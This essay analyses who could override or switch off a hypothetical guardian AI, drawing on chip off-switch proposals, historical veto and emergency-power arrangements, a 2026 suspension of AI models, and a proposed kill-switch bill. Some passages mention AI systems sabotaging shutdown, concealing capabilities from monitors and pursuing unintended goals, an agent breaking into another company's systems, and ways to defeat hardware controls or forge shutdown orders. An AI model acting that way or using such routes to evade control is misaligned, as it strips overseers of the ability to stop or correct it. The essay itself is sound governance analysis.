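Buterin also proposes relying on several different checks. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, a result becomes final at once if a mathematical proof and a check in secure hardware both support it. If only one does, the result becomes final after seven days, and only if a third process, in which outsiders can challenge it, also supports it. A guardian could do something similar by having two independently built systems examine the laboratory and letting the council choose between their answers only when they disagree. A contradiction between proofs is a definite sign of error, but two systems that read the same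 forged record would agree, and the council would then have no power to intervene.

### Chips that stop without permission

Council members have to send a message to stop a rollup, and somebody might block it. Several researchers have proposed computer chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would put thousands of small "security blocks" into every AI chip, each controlling some essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it out. Whoever holds the private key signs a licence for that number, and if the licence is valid, the block adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of a leading chip.

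An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and he treats a hostile state with physical access as a harder case. A guardian with its own machines and engineers would be closer to that case. Petrie would also wire the public key permanently into the circuit. Nobody could substitute another key, but a council that lost control of its private key could not switch existing chips to a new one. Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently.

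Refusing a guardian's licence would suspend all enforcement, and would not stop a drone that could finish its task on chips without such blocks. It is also a slow way to save one laboratory. If licences last seven days, a refusal would stop the guardian before it burned the stocks on the tenth day, but perhaps not before it locked the building. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but Petrie recommends that they last for days so that a broken communication link does not shut everything down.

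If renewing the licence takes nine of twelve members, any four can switch off the guardian by doing nothing. A council could instead let any three members renew the licence, so that ten would have to refuse in order to switch it off. That would protect the communities from blackmail, but three bribed members could keep a broken guardian running.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) extends the idea to the rules a chip enforces. A processor in a sealed case would check what the chip is doing and accept new rules only if *k* of *n* named parties had signed them. Small adjustments could require fewer signatures than a complete rewrite. An update could also change who may sign future updates, so *k* parties acting together once could permanently exclude the others. In a guardian's council, the power to change who signs would need a higher threshold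 than any other power, or would have to stay outside the council.

### Who would hold the keys to the chips

Most of these proposals give the keys to governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licences as a pause button for governments or international bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a large training run only after all parties had approved it. Petrie leaves the choice of keyholders open, but mentions national regulators or treaty members.

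Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the choice most closely. They expect a small group of major states or blocs, called "approvers", who must all sign any change to the rules. Small states might share one seat. The rules would expire after, say, three months, and chips without an update would lock. Since each approver could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules when talks fail. With three approvers, however, two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

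They describe a worse case in which one approver secretly learns to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. That approver would lose nothing from the shutdown, like the neighbours who profited from Poland's veto. One remedy is to let locked chips always do some limited work, a minimum that no vote can remove. A guardian could have a similar minimum, such as continuing to watch for attacks and warn people while its machines stay idle.

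Another suggestion is to let any one of several major states sign the licence for an individual chip, so that the chip stops only if all of them refuse. This protects a state from its rivals, but it would make a guardian almost impossible to stop, since one state that supported it could keep it running.

Engineers have built little of this so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says off-switches inside chips still need research and development, and it rates approval by several parties as speculative, with no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what happens if one does not respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a simpler version might run on existing chips if their built-in software were changed, but such software is easier to defeat.

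Ansari thinks the main objection to switching off chips remotely is political, because many states would refuse to depend on somebody else's permission. American politics offers some support for this view. The text of the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported AI chips, expressly rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The chipmaker Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy object that the bill would still have officials assess further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch. In July 2026 the bill was expected to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

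States that design or manufacture the chips would have the most say over whose keys go into them, and could refuse to supply chips for a guardian unless they held a key themselves. The twelve communities might write a constitution that gives each an equal key, then find that someone else controls the only available hardware.

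## Founding states and builders as override holders

States that supply a guardian AI's chips might not accept holding only one of twelve override keys. They, the states that pay for the guardian, and the company that trains it could keep sole control of the override.

### The case for founders

At the start, only the founders are likely to have the means to stop a guardian. Their engineers know which servers direct which drones. Their armies could destroy the machines if the guardian ignored an order, or keep the peace while it was off. A court or council would need the founders' help.

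Powerful founders will also refuse to build a guardian they cannot stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a powerful state values a guardian's protection at 10 units a year but expects a 5% chance each year of a fault that does it 300 units of harm. Its expected loss is 15 units a year, more than the protection is worth to it, so it stays out. If it could stop four out of five such faults in time, its expected loss would fall to 3 and it would join. A weak state that values the protection at 40 would join either way. Only strong states can therefore demand an override as a condition of taking part.

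Founders also take the first risks, since the guardian will probably begin work on their territory before anyone knows how often it is wrong. That is a good reason to let them stop it in its early years, but a poor one once all twelve communities depend on it, because a mistake about the laboratory then harms patients who had no part in founding the guardian.

The United Nations began with a bargain of this kind. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, many smaller states opposed giving the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China a veto in the Security Council. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his copy to make the point. The smaller states accepted the veto, which was the five powers' condition for joining. The veto has lasted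 more than eighty years because any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of all five.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed an exception to the Security Council veto it had just secured. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. A state that made a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

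Baruch had added the punishments himself. An earlier American report, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed a similar authority but relied on early warning instead of punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its soil would alarm the others some time before it had a bomb. Acheson thought a promise of punishment added little, because punishing a great power meant going to war with it.

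The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. The details of control would be settled later, and the veto would remain. The Soviet Union had reason to object to Baruch's version, because most UN members at the time voted with the United States. An authority without a veto could have sent inspectors through Soviet industry and ordered punishments that Moscow could not block. The United States would have given up its veto too, but it had little need for one while it could count on a majority. It would also have kept its bombs while the controls took effect and the Soviet Union opened its mines to foreigners.

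On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The talks petered out, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Stalin already had a bomb programme in 1946 and might have refused any effective control, so the dispute over the veto may not have been why the talks failed.

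A guardian AI that enforces a ban on pandemic weapons might have to close a laboratory belonging to one of its founders. If the founder can veto the closure, the ban binds only the other communities, but without a veto the founder may never agree to the guardian at all. A founder might accept a veto that covers only rulings against others, but it probably wants a veto over rulings against itself most.

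### Deferring a case at the International Criminal Court

Fifty years later, states created a weaker form of founders' control for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Article 16 of its statute lets the UN Security Council halt an investigation or prosecution for 12 months and renew the halt any number of times. Each halt needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a single permanent member can block a halt but cannot impose one alone.

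A 1994 draft had the opposite rule, barring the court from prosecuting over any situation that the Council was treating as a threat to peace, unless the Council agreed. A single permanent member could then have protected an ally by vetoing permission. Singapore suggested reversing the default, and this change became Article 16.

The Council used the power in 2002 and 2003. The United States, which has not joined the court, wanted to protect its soldiers from prosecution but could not pass a deferral alone. So it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia and threatened other peacekeeping missions. In July 2002 the Council gave in and deferred, for a year, any cases against peacekeepers from states outside the court. It renewed the deferral in 2003 with three abstentions. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States dropped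 its request for another one-year deferral because it lacked the votes.

Requests to defer the cases of particular people have been less successful. In November 2013, seven members of the UN Security Council voted to defer the International Criminal Court's trials of Kenya's president and deputy president, and eight abstained. The motion fell two votes short without a veto. African governments also sought a deferral for Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, but the Council never adopted one. In its first 23 years, the court never had to suspend a named person's case on the Council's orders.

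A similar rule would stop any one founder from shielding its friends from a guardian, but it would also let a founder that disliked the laboratory's community veto a suspension everyone else thought necessary. The time limit would need to be much shorter than twelve months, which is long enough to finish a weapon. Founders that could not win a vote might also press their case in other ways, as the United States did with the peacekeeping missions. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several of its judges, which needed no vote in the UN Security Council.

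### Bosnia's High Representative

For three decades, Bosnia has had an enforcer that outside states installed. The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war and left the country with two largely self-governing parts, the mostly Serb Republika Srpska and a federation of mainly Bosniaks and Croats. It also created a High Representative, who can impose laws and dismiss officials, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that back the settlement, chooses the High Representative without a vote by Bosnians.

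The agreement did not spell out the powers to legislate and dismiss. It named the High Representative the final authority on interpreting its civilian parts, and the Council endorsed a broad reading of that phrase at a meeting in Bonn in December 1997. Some uses of these "Bonn powers" were plainly helpful, as when one High Representative introduced car number plates that did not show which part of the country a driver came from, so that people could cross the old front lines more safely. Other uses were severe. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in a day because they belonged to institutions that had failed to help arrest the indicted wartime leader Radovan Karadžić.

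Courts reviewed the laws that Bosnia's High Representative imposed, but not his dismissals of officials. In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that a law he imposed in parliament's place was an ordinary Bosnian law, so the court could check whether its contents were constitutional. It did not claim the power to judge whether he should have stepped in. In 2006 it found that two dismissed officials had no effective way to challenge their dismissal and that the state had a duty to secure one. The High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in March 2007 with an order forbidding Bosnian institutions to set up any process for reviewing his decisions. Later that year the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the cases of 26 other dismissed officials because it attributed the dismissals to the United Nations, over which it has no authority.

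The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, had already criticised the arrangement in 2005. It accepted that Bosnia had needed an outsider with strong powers just after the war. But it argued that the longer such an official made laws without answering to Bosnian voters, the harder this was to reconcile with democracy. It also argued that local politicians had learned to leave unpopular compromises to the outsider. It was most critical of dismissals without a hearing or an appeal. It recommended phasing out the powers and, in the meantime, having a panel of independent lawyers examine such decisions.

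The High Representative kept these powers despite that advice. In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws to disregard the Constitutional Court's rulings and to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who then held the office, annulled both laws and made it a crime to defy his decisions. Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, signed the laws anyway, arguing that Schmidt had no authority because the UN Security Council had never endorsed his appointment. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. He lost his appeal in August, paid a fine instead of going to prison, and lost the presidency. An ally won the election to succeed him.

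Unlike the officials dismissed in 2004, Dodik had a trial and an appeal, but Schmidt himself had written the offence to punish disobedience to his own orders. On the five questions about sovereignty, the office can command, acts alone and has no fixed end, and for years it refused to let anyone else hear complaints about its dismissals. Only a body made up of the states that created the office can restrain it.

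In 2026 those states disagreed over who should replace Schmidt as High Representative. Schmidt said he resigned under pressure from the American government (Filipović, 2026, *U OHR-u velika neizvjesnost*). The United States, backed by Italy and its own usual partners outside Europe, wanted the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi to succeed him (Spahic, 2026, *Europe and US clash over name*). France, Germany and Britain refused, and the United States threatened consequences (Rathfelder, 2026, *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*). On 30 June the council's Steering Board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative and aimed to fill the post by 14 July (Federalna, 2026, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*).

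By 30 October the post of High Representative was still empty. Russia denied that the Dayton Agreement allows an acting High Representative, as Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reported. That month, the office reported no progress on the conditions for its closure and said that Republika Srpska was still ignoring the Constitutional Court, according to Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026).

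Communities under a guardian could end up in a similar position if the guardian's founders kept the power to override it. The laboratory's fate would depend on a dispute among distant governments, and nobody in the twelve communities could vote to end the dispute or abolish the office.

### The order of June 2026

A single founding state can act much faster than a group. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could stop two of the world's most capable AI models in every country within hours.

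*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what led to this. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

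At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic objected that the tester had found only a narrow flaw. It said the flaw revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government had known about before the model's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier to suspect that the government was punishing a company it disliked.

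The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export controls, which let officials impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Nobody had previously enforced those controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model's weights never leave the company's servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote use of controlled technology under the law, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

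*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) recounts that both models were back by 1 July, after a suspension of less than three weeks. The suspension was probably short partly for commercial reasons, since Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A government that overrides a guardian would not lose customers in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against favouritism, neither of which came with the order. Months later, according to Conner, the administration had still not published the framework it uses to review new models.

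Foreign users also lost the models and had no say in the dispute. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) describes European fears that Washington could shut down American technology at will, and says Europe is already developing alternatives to reduce its dependence. Communities that feared a founder's power to shut down a guardian might likewise build their own. Rival guardians could then fight over what the rules mean.

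The episode also shows that an order can have wider effects than intended when access can't be cut off selectively. The government restricted access for foreigners, but Americans lost it too because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. Similarly, if a guardian's founders could only cut power to all its servers at once, an order to spare one laboratory would suspend all enforcement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

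Six weeks after the order, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress to give the government a clearer power of this kind. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise both definitions annually. The companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off particular users, or shut it down.

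The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
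- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad, because it requires no harm and could cover many ordinary software faults. In one respect, though, the trigger is narrower than supporters of the bill such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest. He describes a power to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the secretary would have to find that an incident had already happened.

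The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, keep the order proportionate, and report to Congress. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date, so an order could last indefinitely unless someone challenged it successfully.

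A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, and other breaches of the bill could cost $2 million a day. The larger penalty is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might choose to pay it to keep a valuable system running.

The sponsors point out that no law now requires the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted such a requirement. The office also calls the June order an awkward use of export law, which a clear procedure would replace. Perez found that missing legal authority explained far more unstopped incidents than missing technology did, which gives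 the sponsors some support.

O'Grady objects that a required off switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit, and that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on AI agents. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The comparison works better as a warning that switches can fail, because a flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. Companies that run models on their own servers can already stop them, as Anthropic did in June, so for them the bill would mainly add a legal duty to obey. Attackers would still have a strong incentive to forge orders through a shutdown channel that works quickly for officials.

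O'Grady's other objections are harder to answer. He argues that the government would have too much discretion over what counts as a risk, that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that the exemption for testing excludes the events that led Congress to act. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered it. The bill may not fit the June dispute either, because that concerned a flaw found by a tester. O'Grady would prefer compulsory adversarial testing, stronger security rules and clear liability.

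Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains more broadly that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would stop, and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is much clearer about who would use a kill switch than about when its use would be justified. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, wanted to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

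The bill would be a reasonable model for suspending a guardian if each order expired after a few days and someone other than the official who issued it heard the first appeal. It would still be a poor guide to choosing the override holder, because one state's official would decide for everyone who relied on the system.

### The builder's hold on its own machine

The June order worked because Anthropic could still switch off its models after releasing them. In a separate dispute, the US government treated the company's continuing influence over its models as a danger. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

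On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

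Retaliation and a real security concern can both be present in such a case. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or withdraw its software during a war, and the public has good reason to worry about an army whose software will carry out any order. Both worries are more serious with a guardian. A builder that can update the software without anyone else's approval could exempt a friend's laboratory through what looks like a routine repair, without issuing an order that a court could examine. In the terms used for the five powers, it could gradually replace the guardian.

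Cutting the builder off completely would leave nobody able to repair a faulty sensor. The communities could instead let the builder write repairs but not install them. Independent engineers would test each update against old cases, including some the builder had never seen, and the machines would accept it only with signatures from several communities. The builder would also have to hand over its tools and training records at the start, so the communities could hire someone else if it went bankrupt or refused to help. These measures would give less protection against a fault the builder hid before launch, because the testers might not know what to look for.

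Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" would give a founder a much smaller role. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagined an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, then act on it. Before the AI acted, a single person, the Judge, would look at its predicted result and could veto it once but not edit it.

The limit of one veto is important because a Judge who could veto repeatedly could hold out for a plan that benefits the Judge. Suppose one plan in twenty would favour the Judge, and the AI produces a new, independent plan after each veto. A Judge with unlimited vetoes would have a better than even chance of seeing a favourable plan among the first fourteen. A single veto lets the Judge reject a disaster but gives the Judge little power to steer towards a private reward.

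A veto before launch is also the safest kind for a founder to hold. Nobody depends on the guardian yet, so a refusal takes no protection away from the communities, and the Judge cannot threaten to take any away. But one person may be easy to bribe or frighten, and sees only the future that the AI predicts. The Judge's power also ends when the guardian starts making rulings. A Judge who read the minimal framework would have found a ban on pandemic weapons, which almost anyone would approve, and could hardly have known that the guardian would one day apply it to a laboratory making vaccines.

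## Combining bodies and setting time limits

A veto before launch cannot help a vaccine laboratory if the guardian AI rules against it years later, so somebody has to be able to override the AI while it is running. Several bodies could share this power. A few people could pause a ruling briefly, a larger group could decide whether to extend the pause, and a court could decide whether to reverse the ruling. The people who can act fastest would then have the least power, and the short time limit would restrict what they could do with it.

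### The Right-to-Override for cities

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, designed an arrangement of this kind for the software that manages a city's electricity, heating and traffic lights:

| Who may pause the system | Longest pause | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineers | 4 hours | Immediate danger to safety or to the system itself |
| A municipal controller | 72 hours | Fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed limit |
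| A civic board that includes community representatives | 30 days | Serious, lasting or widespread harm |

Any resident can request an override, but only the controller or the board can order the longer pauses. Engineers may pause the AI before the evidence is complete, as long as they log the pause for review. A pause by the board requires a public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

Most of the triggers are numbers. The one for fairness is a ratio:

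*D* = (harm to a group ÷ its normal demand) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal demand)

In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity people need but don't get. An override becomes available when *D* reaches 1.2. Other triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour, 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day, and a fall in service quality below a set level. These figures are examples, and each city would choose its own. A pause starts a fallback that engineers have tested in advance, such as traffic lights on a fixed timetable with time for pedestrians in every cycle.

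Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations. In a power shortage, the usual controller cut power to customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as to other customers. The fallback reduced that ratio to 0.69 without changing the total shortfall, so other customers lost more than twice as much electricity as before. In a community centre, the fallback spared older visitors two uncomfortably cold hours and used about 1% more energy. At traffic lights, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds.

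All the data were synthetic, and there was no field trial. The simulations tested the fallbacks rather than the division of power. They did not include anyone deciding whether to use an override, taking a bribe or missing a meeting, and the limits of 4 hours, 72 hours and 30 days had no effect on the results. City staff and community groups rehearsed the procedure in tabletop exercises but did not endorse the numbers. The study supports having a tested fallback but provides almost no evidence about whether the three levels would restrain the people who use them.

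The triggers would also be harder to write for a guardian. A city can measure how long people wait at a crossing, but no instrument can measure whether a laboratory's purpose is peaceful. A formal complaint or a disagreement between two independent tests might instead trigger a pause.

### Renewals that get harder

Mushkani's proposal has no rule against consecutive 4-hour pauses. One could be adapted from *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), which, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposed letting governments detain terrorism suspects for a limited time without the usual evidence. A "supermajoritarian escalator" would make these emergency powers harder to renew each time. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would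 require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. If twelve communities voted, a simple majority would be seven votes, and the later thresholds would be eight, nine and ten.

Repeated votes would force politicians to ask whether the emergency was still necessary. The rising threshold would let ever smaller minorities end it, so a governing party could not easily keep it going to win an election. The executive would also have a reason to use its powers mildly, because it would soon need its opponents' votes. Israel's law, by contrast, lets a simple majority renew an emergency every year, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been under one since its creation. Rome was stricter: its dictators held emergency powers for up to six months and could not renew their terms. None of about ninety dictators broke that rule in three centuries. Ackerman wrote in The American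 Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details", so the rising threshold matters more than the exact percentages.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that even an emergency that ends on schedule could last for hundreds of days. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under special powers. They added that politicians would find it hard to tell a victim's family that an attack was too small to count, so they would declare emergencies too often and the public would stop taking emergencies seriously. Keyholders who can pause a guardian would face similar pressure. If they refused a pause and the guardian's ruling turned out to be wrong, people would blame them, so they might pause every closure, which would give every weapons maker a few extra days.

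Assis would discourage careless use of emergency authority by imposing consequences on those who grant or use it. Two thirds of the members of each of two bodies would have to vote to give one person this authority for 72 hours. The holder could not extend it and would face an inquiry within 24 hours of its end. Everyone who voted in favour would give up their official roles until the outcome was known. Losing their roles would also discourage members from casting justified votes, and it could leave opponents of the emergency authority in control of both bodies.

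Tribe and Gudridge's objection that Ackerman's proposal is "short when it needs to be long" applies most directly to a guardian. They thought terrorism called for narrow, lasting powers because the threat does not end after a few months. A faulty sensor also stays faulty until somebody repairs it. Suppose it produces false rulings that benefit four communities. The other eight could use the escalator to keep enforcement suspended for four or five months, but they would then be one vote short of extending the suspension, and the guardian would restart with the same fault.

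An escalator works well when the situation it returns to is safe. It therefore suits suspending a single ruling, with steps of days instead of months, because independent tests should soon settle the facts. A suspension for a known fault should last until somebody repairs the fault.

### Which power should expire

Perez recommends that an order to stop an AI system expire after a short period unless new evidence shows it is still necessary. Rost's definition of bounded authority requires the AI's own mandate to lapse unless people renew it. A constitution could include both rules, but they have opposite effects if the body that decides on renewals cannot act. The guardian resumes work when a suspension expires, even if it is still faulty, whereas everyone loses its protection when its mandate expires. A community planning an attack therefore has a reason to keep the others from voting to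 renew the mandate.

Frequent renewals also make an accidental lapse more likely. If the deciding body fails to act on 1% of occasions, a guardian that needs renewal every three months has a 33% chance of lapsing at least once in ten years. With yearly renewal, the chance is about 10%. If the body failed to act on 1% of suspensions, one disputed ruling in a hundred would be affected, which is a smaller harm unless the ruling destroys something irreplaceable.

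Railways faced a similar problem before radio. Crews protected a stalled train by placing small explosive charges on the track behind it, which went off under the wheels of the next train. Perez quotes a London rule book of 1898 that told drivers to treat silence after the explosion as a danger signal. Drivers therefore had to stop when communication broke down, which was sensible because a stationary train was usually safer.

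If the communities miss a renewal, a guardian should lose its authority to take irreversible actions but still provide some protection. It could first lose its authority to destroy anything, and some months later its authority to issue new rulings, while continuing to watch for attacks and warn people. The founders could also name substitutes for the deciding body. Germany's constitution provides a small joint committee to replace parliament if parliament can't meet in an emergency. The substitutes should take over after a boycott as well as a disaster, because otherwise a faction could get its way by refusing to attend.

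### Four ways a combination can fail

The most obvious danger is a series of short pauses that never ends. An official can also avoid a time limit by reissuing the same order under a new name. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the ban. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. As Perez recounts, an appeals court found no contempt, because the first court had blocked only the original ban. A limit on suspensions should therefore apply to the suspended ruling and the facts behind it, whoever orders the pause and whatever they call it. A clock in the machines could count the total hours of suspension.

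The bodies may also depend on the same people. If seven allied communities choose both the judges and the keyholders by majority vote, the alliance controls all the bodies, and dividing the powers gives no protection. Each community could instead name one keyholder, while outsiders choose some of the judges and a lottery assigns judges to cases.

Deadlock is a third danger. The court might halt a closure while the communities vote to let it proceed, leaving the machines with two incompatible orders. The constitution must specify which order prevails. It could give priority to an unexpired order to halt, because a short delay usually does less damage than destroying something by mistake. But if every body must agree to extend a halt, any one of them can let it expire by doing nothing.

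The fourth problem is restarting a suspended system. Perez found that none of forty AI laws, standards and company policies specifies who may authorise a return to service. Aviation regulators do have a procedure. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, without setting an end date, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly. The two models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 also returned in stages, after the company trained a filter to block the flaw that had led to the suspension.

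Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose halting advanced AI development worldwide until there is "justified confidence" that it could resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. This standard prevents a dangerous restart, but whoever decides when the evidence meets it can keep the system off indefinitely. A fixed date avoids that problem, but the system may then restart before anyone has repaired it. An order suspending a guardian should at least name the fault, the people who will test the repair, and the date on which someone else takes over the decision if they can't agree. The guardian could then resume in stages, starting with observation and ending with irreversible enforcement.

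### Protection while the guardian is suspended

Stopping a machine can create a new danger if the machine was holding something in place. In July 2013, a train full of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. But it had been supplying air to the brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes. The train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people, according to Perez.

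A guardian may run the locks, alarms and freezers in a laboratory it is trying to close, so an order to halt it has to specify which of these keep working. If the order suspends a single ruling, the guardian's machines could stay outside the building and search for virus leaving it, while the guardian protects everyone else as usual. If it suspends all enforcement, the guardian could still watch and give warnings, and the locks already in place could stay shut.

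That fallback would be unsafe if hackers had taken over the guardian, since its warnings might be false. This is another reason for the communities to keep their own inspectors and police, with equipment that the guardian cannot access. Attackers may also target the fallback. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

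### The laboratory case hour by hour

One combined design, with invented limits, would work as follows:

- Any three of twelve keyholders can halt a ruling for 24 hours. A duty judge can modify or extend the halt.
- All halts to the same ruling share a limit of 72 hours. Only a panel of seven judges, picked by lot from twelve, can go beyond it or reverse the ruling.
- The guardian may lock a building unless somebody halts it, but may burn virus stocks only with the panel's approval.
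- Seven communities can suspend all enforcement for five days. Each renewal takes one more vote than the last, unless independent engineers certify that a fault remains.
- Nine communities can change the rules or replace the guardian, but cannot undo a judgment.

Suppose first that the ruling is wrong and the laboratory makes vaccines.

- *Hour 0:* The guardian publishes its ruling and evidence, and its machines set out.
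- *Hour 3:* The community complains and sends the laboratory's vaccine orders and production records.
- *Hour 6:* Three keyholders halt the closure. The machines wait at the fence and search whatever leaves.
- *Hour 12:* The duty judge can't tell who is right. The judge lets the machines lock the building, but staff may enter with inspectors to keep the freezers running.
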